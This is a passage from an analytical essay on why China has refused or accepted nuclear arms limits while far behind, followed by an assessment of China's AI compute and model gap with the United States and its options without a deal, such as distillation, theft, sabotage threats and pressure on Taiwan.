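States' acceptance of limits was least secure where it depended on a forecast that later leaders could reject. Katō Tomosaburō thought Japan could not win a race, but his successors could disagree once he was gone.

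## China's nuclear record: limits refused and limits accepted while far behind

Japan accepted a fleet 60% as large as the American one, and the Soviet Union had about a third as many long-range missiles as the United States when it refused Johnson's freeze. China has been much further behind for most of its time as a nuclear power. In 1982 it had perhaps 200 warheads, and the United States had about 23,000. The same party has governed China throughout, so China's nuclear record is more direct evidence of how Beijing treats limits than the Japanese or Soviet record.

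### A test ban before the first test

By the summer of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had carried out hundreds of nuclear tests, and China had carried out none. The partial test ban that the three powers signed that August allowed only underground tests, which are harder for a country new to testing. The Chinese government called the treaty a big fraud, arguing that the three powers wanted to protect their monopoly while they went on improving their own weapons. The complaint had some basis, since American officials hoped the treaty would hinder the Chinese programme.

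China exploded its first nuclear bomb, in the atmosphere, on 16 October 1964. That day it promised never to use nuclear weapons first and proposed a world summit to ban and destroy them all. A total ban would have required little sacrifice from China, which had almost no bombs to give up, just as Gromyko's plan of 1946 would have required little from the Soviet Union.

China stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after 1980 and formally renounced the practice in 1986, although it never signed the 1963 treaty banning such tests. It had been testing underground since 1969, and it accepted the treaty's main rule once it no longer needed atmospheric tests.

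### A treaty that would have let China keep its bombs

China's refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is harder to explain by its weakness. The treaty recognises states that had exploded a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so China qualified. As a member, it could have kept and enlarged its arsenal while almost every other signatory promised not to build one. A government that cared only about its relative strength should have signed early.

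China attacked the NPT as discriminatory for years and joined only in 1992. Mao's government saw itself as a champion of poorer countries against both superpowers, and it didn't hold China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* connects the change to a diplomatic offensive after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, when China was trying to repair its image and play a larger part in the world economy. China can't have been waiting for parity, because it was still far behind in warheads in 1992.

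### The price of joining the talks

In 1982 China told a United Nations session on disarmament that the two superpowers should stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by half, after which the other nuclear powers could join in. By 1988 China was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" cuts instead, and Gill and Medeiros thought it might later add conditions about the quality of the weapons.

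The Chinese government dropped the figure of one half from its condition for joining nuclear arms reductions just as Reagan and Gorbachev were negotiating to halve their long-range forces. It may have done so because the superpowers might soon have met the condition. Both have since cut by well over half, with the American stockpile down more than 80% since 1982, but China still hasn't joined the reductions.

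In 2019 the first Trump administration began pressing China to join three-way talks with Russia. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and was due to expire in 2021. According to the Arms Control Association's *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START*, Thomas Countryman, a former American official, told Congress that the United States could bring China into those limits either by endorsing a fivefold increase in the Chinese arsenal or by agreeing with Russia to come down to China's level.

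The first option is an equal ceiling with room to grow, much like the limits Soviet leaders had asked for when they were behind. China wasn't interested. An equal ceiling helps a trailing state mainly by limiting the leader, and New START already did that without requiring anything of China. Under an equal ceiling, China would have had to open its forces to inspection in return for permission to build weapons it was already free to build.

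The common American charge that China is a free rider describes its incentives in this case fairly accurately. Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, objects to the charge and points to China's long record of restraint.

In July 2020 Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said that if the United States was ready to "come down to the Chinese level", China would join nuclear talks the next day. He added that everyone knew this wouldn't happen, according to the Associated Press (2020). CNN's *China says it won't join nuclear talks* (2020) put the Chinese arsenal at about 320 warheads and calculated that the United States would have to eliminate more than 4,500 warheads, including retired ones, to match it. Reif and Bugos, in *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*, said the idea had no chance of being accepted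 in Washington.

Leaving out retired warheads, China's conditions compare as follows. The 2026 condition comes from Donald Trump's account of what China had told him.

| Year | Condition | American lead at the time | American lead if met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | superpowers cut by half | over 100 to 1 | over 50 to 1 |
| 2020 | United States comes down to China's level | about 12 to 1 | none |
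| 2026 | United States cuts 2,000 weapons | about 6 to 1 | under 3 to 1 |

Between 1982 and 2020, China asked for more as the gap narrowed, as bargaining theory predicts a rising state will. But Fu said openly that he expected a refusal, and few people in 1982 expected the superpowers to halve their arsenals. A government can make such offers without thinking hard about whether it would honour them, so they are poor evidence of the terms it would accept.

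### After New START

China set out its current position in a November 2025 white paper from the State Council Information Office, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. The government says that the countries with the largest arsenals should make drastic cuts first, without giving a figure for how deep, and that all nuclear-weapon states should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". It also says that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum that national security requires and will never enter a nuclear arms race.

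China's white paper on arms control is its first statement of nuclear policy since the rapid growth of its arsenal became public, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"*. Table.Media's *Arms control* (2025) notes that the white paper does not commit China to limiting any particular weapon. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, expected the white paper to disappoint readers who wanted more detail about the arsenal, but thought China had never been likely to provide it.

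| Warheads, January 2026 | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | over 1,700 | over 1,700 | up to 34 |
| Available for use, including deployed | about 3,700 | about 4,400 | about 620 |
| Total, including retired | 5,042 | 5,420 | about 620 |

These Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates come from Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*, and Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026).

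China's arsenal has nearly doubled since 2020. Researchers disagree more about how fast it is growing than about whether it is growing. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that China had added about 100 warheads a year since 2023, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that it added only about 20 in 2025. If China continues at 20 a year, it will have about 700 warheads by January 2030; at 100 a year, it will have slightly over 1,000. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) points out that even the larger figure would be only about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile.

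Warheads are also only one measure of the gap. China already has more land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States or Russia, although many of its new silos may be empty. A cap on launchers like the one in the 1972 Interim Agreement would therefore restrict China where it is strongest, while a cap on deployed warheads at the New START level would let it deploy about 45 times as many as it does now.

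New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, so China no longer benefits from treaty limits on American forces while accepting none itself. If that benefit was its main reason for staying out of the talks, it should now be more interested in joining them. But on 16 October the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning repeated China's usual position. She said its forces were not remotely on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia, and that asking it to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026).

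A month later, Xi hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen for the first meeting of its kind. The three agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation but set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi's published remarks repeated the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons but left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates.

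That morning Trump had told Fox News that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that the Chinese had replied that they would stop if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. If he meant usable warheads, the American stockpile would fall from about 3,700 to 1,700 and China's would stay at 620. China's share of the combined total would rise from 14% to 27%.

This demand would be much more modest than Fu Cong's, because China would freeze its arsenal while still far behind. It would also be the first time Beijing is known to have named realistic terms for doing so. But Trump didn't say who had made the offer or how seriously, and Mao Ning had just called disarmament talks impossible. Trump's account gives American diplomats good reason to ask about the offer, but it isn't yet evidence that China has changed its policy.

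The United States and China met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. A trailing state can be unwilling to negotiate for reasons unrelated to how far behind it is.

### The test ban that China signed

In September 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it was the second country to sign, after the United States. Gill and Medeiros consider this the first time China agreed in a multilateral treaty to a verifiable cap on its own weapons. Arnett calls it a watershed in Chinese arms control policy.

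RNA Media counts 45 nuclear tests by China and 1,030 by the United States. Designers use test results to check the computer models that predict how a warhead will behave. Once testing stops, a state has to rely on those models and its old results, and the United States had about 23 times as many tests to learn from. Akhtar, discussing the work of the nuclear scholar Jeffrey Lewis, notes that the United States can study new designs by simulation in ways China may be unable to match.

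China knew what it was agreeing to. *China and the CTBT Negotiations* emphasises that China took part in the negotiations from beginning to end, and its military scientists had deep reservations. For a long time its diplomats wanted an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, which could also have produced useful weapons data, but they dropped the demand in June 1996.

### Johnston's argument

In *Social States*, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston studies China's conduct in international security institutions from 1980 to 2000. He uses the test ban as a central case for the idea that states sometimes cooperate against their own material interests. Ambrosetti (2009) summarises Johnston's view that China joined arms control bodies even though this did nothing to increase its relative power and exposed it to new constraints.

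Johnston looks for the answer in socialisation, the process by which members of a group learn to behave as the group expects. He distinguishes three mechanisms:

- **Mimicking:** a newcomer copies what other members do because it doesn't yet know how to act.
- **Social influence:** a state conforms to win approval and status or to avoid disgrace, without necessarily changing its mind.
- **Persuasion:** diplomats come to believe the group's arguments.

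Social influence best fits China's decision to sign the test ban. China had spoken in favor of disarmament for decades, and the treaty was extremely popular among the developing countries whose good opinion it wanted, so refusing to sign would have made it look hypocritical. Gill and Medeiros reach a similar conclusion and note that China announced its moratorium partly as a response to appeals from states without nuclear weapons.

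If Johnston is right, a trailing state may care enough about what other states think to sign a limit that leaves it behind. Bargaining models that include only relative capability and the cost of racing would then omit an important motive.

His argument depends on what would have happened without the treaty. The United States averaged about 22 tests a year between 1945 and 1992, and China had averaged about 1.4 since 1964. If both had kept testing at those rates, the United States would have gained roughly 15 new test results for every one China gained. A ban would then have preserved China's existing disadvantage but kept it from growing, a reasonable bargain for a state that expects to fall further behind. Gill and Medeiros list possible long-term gains in relative security among China's reasons for signing.

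But the United States had stopped testing in 1992, and it wasn't obvious that it would start again. If it had kept to its moratorium even while China tested, China could have narrowed the gap, and Johnston's puzzle would remain. Chinese officials couldn't be sure whether the United States would resume testing. Relative power therefore explains China's signature less well than it explains many Soviet decisions, but Johnston goes a bit too far if he rules it out.

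### China finishes its tests first

Several critics think China sacrificed less by signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) than Johnston suggests. Johnson (2013), in *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*, writes that China wasn't ready to stop testing when the other powers adopted moratoriums, so it carried out one or two tests a year during the negotiations. It held the last on 29 July 1996 and announced its own moratorium the same day. RNA Media reports that many people saw the last test as a final check on designs for smaller warheads that mobile missiles could carry.

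*Chinese nuclear threat is real*, a 1999 commentary in The Japan Times, assumed that China had signed because it expected a technical breakthrough. It cited a newspaper report that William Perry, the American defence secretary, had offered China computer simulation technology in 1994 if it signed. Such an offer would have been a direct inducement to accept the limit, but the report is second-hand, and we can't tell from it whether China received anything.

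The timing of the tests is strong evidence that China waited to accept the treaty until it had completed a planned series. That meant China gave up less by accepting, but it still gave something up. Its weapon designers would have had little reason for their misgivings if they had needed no more tests. The Soviet Union had reasoned similarly about multiple-warhead tests in 1970.

### Isolation and Japanese aid

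After France held its last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan complained about the effects of China's test site. Japan suspended part of its aid to China after a test in May 1995 and froze its grants that August. After China signed the test ban treaty, the two governments began negotiating a loan package worth about $5.3 billion.

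China's isolation is a weaker objection to Johnston than it may seem, because he himself argues that China wanted to avoid disgrace. The aid would count against him if China had signed mainly for the money. Gill and Medeiros report some speculation that China cancelled a test in the autumn of 1995 to protect its aid. But Japan continued its much larger programme of cheap loans, and China tested twice more in 1996, so aid seems to have been a minor motive.

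Pressure probably explains why China signed the test ban treaty at all, and its test programme explains why it signed in September 1996 rather than two years earlier. Both can be true, because a state may accept some sacrifice for its reputation, and China made that sacrifice smaller by finishing its tests first.

### Signed but not in force

China still hasn't ratified the treaty, although it says it supports early entry into force, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026) notes. The United States hasn't ratified it either, and it cannot take effect until both countries and several other named ones do. China has told others that it will ratify when the United States does, according to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money.

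The treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force, so China has not yet had to admit any inspectors under it, which matters for judging how much it conceded. China does host monitoring stations that help detect explosions around the world. According to the State Council Information Office, six of these have been certified since December 2016.

In 2026 the United States accused China of breaking its promise not to test by conducting a nuclear test in 2020. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* explains that very small explosions are hard to distinguish from permitted experiments, and that states can disagree about which is which. If the accusation is true, China kept some ability to collect the data that the test-ban treaty was meant to deny it. If not, it has observed an unratified limit for 30 years while far behind in test data.

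The limit also matters less now than it seemed to in 1996. Arnett was already arguing then that states gained more from improving missiles and other delivery systems than from improving warheads. China has since built new missiles, submarines and silos, none of which the treaty restricts.

### Limits in space

In 2008 China and Russia submitted a draft treaty to ban placing weapons in outer space and using force against objects there. They revised it in 2014. The United States led in military satellites and missile defence, and China feared that the Americans would eventually put interceptors in orbit. China was trying to stop a technology that its rival was likely to develop first, as the Soviet Union had tried to do with Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative.

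The draft would not have stopped states from building ground-based anti-satellite weapons. China had tested one in January 2007, when it destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile. American officials objected that the draft omitted these weapons and lacked verification. The proposed ban would have prevented the weapons China feared while leaving China free to develop a weapon that could threaten American satellites.

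In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles and invited other countries to do the same. That December the United Nations General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with China and Russia among the opponents. Chinese diplomats complained that the pledge did not restrict developing, deploying or using such weapons. The United States had already destroyed satellites in 1985 and 2008, so it had little need for more tests.

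But China had also shown that its missile worked, so a ban on further destructive tests would not obviously have locked in an American lead. It would also have protected Chinese satellites from debris. China's opposition makes more sense as bargaining, because endorsing the narrow pledge would have given up some of its leverage for a broader treaty covering American missile defences and weapons in orbit.

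China still presses for limits on missile defence. In the 2025 white paper, the State Council Information Office urges the United States to stop developing and deploying global missile defences, and singles out Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned system. SIPRI reports that Golden Dome will cost an estimated $1.2 trillion. China is unlikely to match the system soon, but it could build more missiles to overwhelm it, and some of China's recent expansion may be for this purpose.

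### Behind, distrustful or selective?

The simplest explanation for the refusals, that China won't accept limits on its nuclear forces until it has caught up, fits its behaviour since 2020 quite well but fits the earlier decades badly. Its arsenal is now growing, and a freeze would stop the growth. Until recently, however, China kept a small arsenal although it could have afforded a larger one. Gallagher points out that it held military spending at about 2% of a rapidly growing economy for three decades. China refused caps then too, even though a state that isn't trying to catch up loses little from a freeze.

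China has also refused a limit in a field where it was ahead, so being behind can't explain that refusal. It built a large force of the intermediate-range missiles that the INF Treaty banned for the superpowers, and it declined to join the ban, which would have required it to destroy most of its land-based missiles. It now complains when the United States deploys similar missiles in Asia.

General distrust of arms control doesn't seem to fully explain China's refusals. Its government dislikes revealing what weapons it has, and says that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers. But it also belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for every member. By the end of 2024 China had received 701 inspections under that treaty, including 508 at civilian factories, according to the State Council Information Office. It also accepted the need for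 inspections in the test ban negotiations, though Gallagher notes that it worried about countries with much better intelligence services using their own information against it.

China therefore seems to object specifically to inspections of its nuclear forces. A country with a few hundred warheads, nearly all of them in storage, has good reason to hide where they are. The chemical treaty also held China to the same limit as other parties, zero, while a nuclear freeze would have exposed its forces to inspection and preserved the American lead.

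China prefers limits that bind the stronger side more than the weaker one, and this preference explains the largest part of its nuclear record. It has asked for deep American and Russian cuts, a ban on weapons in space and an end to global missile defences. In 1994 it proposed a treaty in which the five recognised nuclear powers would promise never to use nuclear weapons first. China had already made that promise, but the United States would have had to change its policy for defending its allies.

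Nearly every government prefers limits that burden its rivals more, though, and the United States chose its own proposals on multiple warheads and anti-satellite tests in much the same way. This preference is a better guide to which limits China will propose than to which it will sign. The test ban is the clearest case of China signing a limit that was probably a heavier burden on it than on the leading power, and it signed after finishing its tests and under strong pressure from countries whose support it wanted.

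Gallagher starts from Chinese leaders' beliefs about nuclear weapons rather than from self-interest. She says they see the weapons as useful only for deterring nuclear attack and coercion, so they care more about promises and rules of behaviour than about counting warheads. She argues that past progress came when they believed others were moving towards their ideas, not when China had matched the United States in some capability. Her best evidence was China's decades of restraint. China's arsenal has roughly doubled since she wrote in 2019, which weakens her case for the present. However, a government with the same limited aims might also expand its arsenal if it had begun to doubt that a small force would survive an attack.

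That doubt may matter more to Beijing than the number of warheads on each side. For decades China could be outnumbered 100 to 1 and still expect a few weapons to survive an attack and reach American cities, so it had little need for a treaty to narrow the gap. Its most persistent requests concern missile defences and weapons in space, which could take away its ability to retaliate.

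## How far behind China is in AI, and what it can do without a deal

Being behind in AI may be harder for China to live with than being behind in nuclear weapons. How much Beijing needs a limit on AI depends on how the gap is likely to change and on what China could do about it alone.

### A seventh of the compute

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the American research group Epoch AI, puts 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch bases these estimates mainly on customs records.

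*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, converts every chip into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, and adds them up. The total includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| How Chinese companies get the chips | H100-equivalents | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| Renting them abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Making them in China | 904,000 | 32% |
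| Buying them legally from abroad | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 16% |

The total of 2.8 million is about 14% of the world's supply, with a plausible range of 9% to 24%. Without the rented chips, the share falls to 9%, very close to Epoch's figure, so the two estimates differ mainly in what they count. A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models and also reached 2.8 million. Its author admits to a lot of guesswork, so the match may be partly luck.

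Smuggling is the hardest part to measure. Epoch's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The gap in new production is much wider than the gap in chips already installed. Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of the two companies' product plans that puts the figure at 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027. Huawei could double its production in a year and still fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's if Nvidia quadrupled its own.

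The numbers are low partly because of SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer trying to replace Taiwanese production for Huawei. The AI Futures Project notes that SMIC's process yields fewer working chips, and that those chips perform worse. The best chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and China can't buy. China also can't yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

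Chinese chips are nonetheless taking over China's market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company had about 95% of that market before the export controls, according to the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% and Huawei 28%, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). But a country can supply most of its own chips and still have far fewer than it wants. The most demanding work also still runs mainly on Nvidia's chips, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

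### Two weeks or nine months

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary widely. Finke thinks states' incentives to join an agreement may depend sensitively on this gap, and uses a figure of seven months from Epoch AI, which combines models' results on many tests into a single score. American models have held the top score since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven.

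The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets similar results from its own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, is about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. That spring, CAISI (2026) had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

Other estimates suggest that China has nearly caught up. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at about 3% in the autumn, down from 15% early in the year. In July, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of coding,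 Axios reported. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks.

A gap of 3% and a gap of six months can both be right. On one public mathematics test, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 100%, but the scores of two models that can answer nearly every question can't differ by much. On an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, the scores were 42% and 78%. Unpublished tests are also harder to game, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. Kimi K3 did less well outside the public rankings too. The British and American government institutes found it significantly below the best models at hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment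 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

Even with perfect tests, the number of months China trails by would depend on how the gap is measured. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in June, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The gap is eight months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model beats, but three months if measured from the June model, which still scores higher. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

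The gap may have narrowed somewhat in 2026. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, and several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. But in late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the lag could reach nine months. Four to eight months seems a reasonable estimate for released models. China may be further behind the best models in existence, because American companies don't release all their models to the public. In April, for example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

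### Why so many chips buy so few months

A sevenfold lead in compute puts a developer only months ahead, because the field moves so quickly. If more chips and better methods together increase what leading developers can do tenfold every year, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute reaches any given level about ten months after the leader.

National totals also include a lot of compute that has little to do with the best models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI compute is probably used outside the frontier labs. China could therefore narrow the gap between the two countries' best projects by concentrating its chips in a single project. And research ideas spread through papers, engineers who change jobs and the models themselves, so the follower doesn't have to make every discovery itself.

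China's chip shortage matters more once a model is finished and people want to use it. DeepSeek admitted that it couldn't offer V4 Pro to most customers because it lacked the chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. If economic and military power comes to depend on how many copies of a model a country can run, China is much further behind than a seven-month lag suggests.

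### From a stable gap to a widening one

Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To do so, it would have to stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad and prevent them from copying American models. In Anthropic's other scenario, where the United States doesn't take those measures, China is only a few months behind. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and campaigns for export controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But Epoch's forecast for Huawei's chip production is at least as pessimistic.

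The AI Futures Project expects China to make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of the controls stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if it becomes strict. None of this contradicts Bloomberg Intelligence, which compared models rather than chips, because the gap in models can shrink for a year while the gap in chips grows. The disagreement is about whether chips will eventually determine which country leads in AI.

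They are more likely to if AI does much of the work of AI research. Imagine that both countries advance by one unit of capability a month, with China seven months, or seven units, behind. The American models then become good enough to triple the pace of American research. China's models reach the same level seven months later and triple the pace of Chinese research too. By then the United States is 21 units ahead. China is still seven months behind, but each month now brings three times as much progress.

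That example assumes China gets the same boost, but it might not. AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. If China's smaller chip supply meant that AI only doubled its pace, China would fall another unit behind every month, and its lag measured in months would grow too. Anthropic's argument for export controls relies on this process, in which more compute leads to better methods, and better methods lead to better AI researchers.

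A Chinese leadership that doubted all this would see less reason to make a deal. In the earlier bargaining example, a state with 25% of the combined capability should refuse a freeze if it expects more than 35% from racing. Suppose it expects 40% if AI does little to speed up research and 10% if it does a lot. It should then refuse the freeze only if it puts the chance of a large speed-up below one in six. Chinese leaders could therefore want a deal even if they were much less confident than the American forecasters, but they would have to take the possibility of a large speed-up seriously.

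### What Beijing seems to expect

China's treatment of Nvidia's chips is the best evidence that they don't. Washington at first blocked sales of the H200, a powerful chip. By the time Donald Trump agreed to allow them, Beijing had turned to promoting domestic chips. In January 2026 it gave instructions to block H200 imports and told companies not to buy the chips unless necessary, according to eyeonchina's *Where Are They Now*. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) notes that Chinese companies need approval to import even the Nvidia chips that American rules allow.

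If China's government expected the race to be decided by 2028, it should have bought every H200 chip it could get. Restricting them makes much more sense if it expects a long contest and wants its own chip industry to have customers. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted by Egypt Independent, describes this as a difficult choice between meeting a near-term need for chips and building long-term self-reliance.

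But the policy has been less strict than it sounds. Nvidia still shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad, so Beijing could more easily turn some chips away at the border. A government that distrusts Washington might also refuse to depend on a supply that the next president could cut off, regardless of what it believes about superintelligence.

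Beijing's spending is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. According to Anthropic, China has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and its national chip fund predates the American controls. Beijing is funding factories that may take a decade to catch up, which suggests that it expects the 2030s to matter. China's private companies have far less to spend than their American rivals. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Epoch puts total AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

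China's official strategy also emphasises use over invention. Its "AI Plus" initiative aims to put AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) contrasts this with American laboratories' strategy of using ever more compute to build the best models. If the gains from AI come mainly from spreading it through the economy, a country seven months behind but quicker to adopt could benefit more. But a country short of chips might choose this strategy even if it would rather compete at the frontier.

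What Chinese executives and academics say depends partly on their audience. Eric Xu of Huawei says the company's AI chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap in models was two to three months. In the same article, Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, said that China still had to catch up in high-end chips. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories fear falling further behind for lack of compute, and that the claim that US export controls are futile comes mainly from officials and state media. Officials want Washington to drop the controls, and executives who want to buy American chips have a reason to stress the shortage.

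Kokotajlo's impression that Chinese leaders think time is on their side fits most of this behaviour, but the policies could have other explanations.

### Copying and stealing

China's simplest alternative to a deal is to follow closely behind the United States. Distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a better one, gives a follower some of the leader's capability at a fraction of the cost. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and objects to treating it as theft.

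Open-weight models also help China. When a Chinese company publishes a strong model's weights, every other Chinese company can build on the model, and foreign customers may adopt it instead of an American one. This spreads China's advances but does little to bring in American ones.

Imitation makes a deal less necessary for the trailing country, which gets much of the benefit of the race for a small part of the cost. But it gives that country almost no leverage, since the leader can respond by guarding its models better, and it can't put the country ahead. A country that relies on imitation has to believe that being a few months behind is harmless, which is reasonable if AI improves steadily but dangerous if research suddenly accelerates.

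Theft can bring larger gains. A state might steal research methods or the weights of a finished model. Stolen weights could close the gap in models immediately, but the state would still need chips to run them. With a seventh of the leader's compute, it could run only about a seventh as many copies, and the leader would soon have a better model.

Theft therefore reduces the trailing state's need for a deal, but only while it keeps working. It also gives that state some indirect leverage, because a leader that can't keep its secrets gains less from racing. The leader could tighten security, but the AI Futures Project points out that many researchers would quit if their company isolated them on a guarded base without phones.

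The United States can cut off much of what China now relies on. By ChinaTalk's count, 52% of China's compute is rented abroad or smuggled. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that China could not have a competitive AI industry without foreign equipment, memory, rented chips and stolen model capabilities. If Washington cut off this access, China would gain less from racing and should value a mutual limit more. It would also have more reason to consider the remaining alternatives, which are much more dangerous.

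### Threatening the leader's data centres

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that states won't let a rival reach superintelligence alone, because it could dominate them or lose control of its AI and harm everyone. They expect the other states to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by cyberattack if possible and by physical attack on data centres if necessary. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think states can make it more stable by communicating clearly and building data centres away from cities.

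In principle, the trailing state's best source of leverage is a threat of sabotage, which it could use even if it couldn't win the race itself. In Aarne and Petrie's example, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader and the deal is worth 1. If sabotage had even an 8% chance of stopping a leader that would otherwise win, racing would be worth slightly less than 1, and the leader would sign.

There are serious objections:

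- **Knowing when to act.** A missile launch is easy to recognise, but nobody agrees on what a project close to superintelligence looks like from outside. A rival could attack too early, or notice too late.
- **Doing enough damage.** Developers can copy a model and move its training to other sites. An attack might buy months, while a project speeded up by AI could need only months to finish.
- **Being believed.** Bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war, so the leader may assume that its rival is bluffing. Covert cyberattacks are less likely to lead to war, but they also deter less, because the target may not know what its rival can do.

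Uncertainty about each other's progress can lead the two countries to war even if neither wants it. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Triolo warns that neither government will know how far along the other is, and that each may consider attacking pre-emptively. He thinks a belief in Beijing or Washington that the other side is ahead could matter more than which side is actually ahead.

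A trailing state that was confident it could sabotage the leader could also rely on sabotage instead of a deal. It could let the race continue, save the cost of inspections and attack only if the leader came too close. The threat is probably most useful for bargaining when the leader half believes it, because both sides then have something to fear from not reaching a deal, but a half-believed threat is also easy to misjudge.

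### Pressure on Taiwan

Nearly all advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A Chinese blockade or invasion could stop the supply, which would amount to a crude freeze on AI compute. The United States would still have about seven times as many chips as China, but its lead would grow more slowly, and China could keep adding chips from its own factories.

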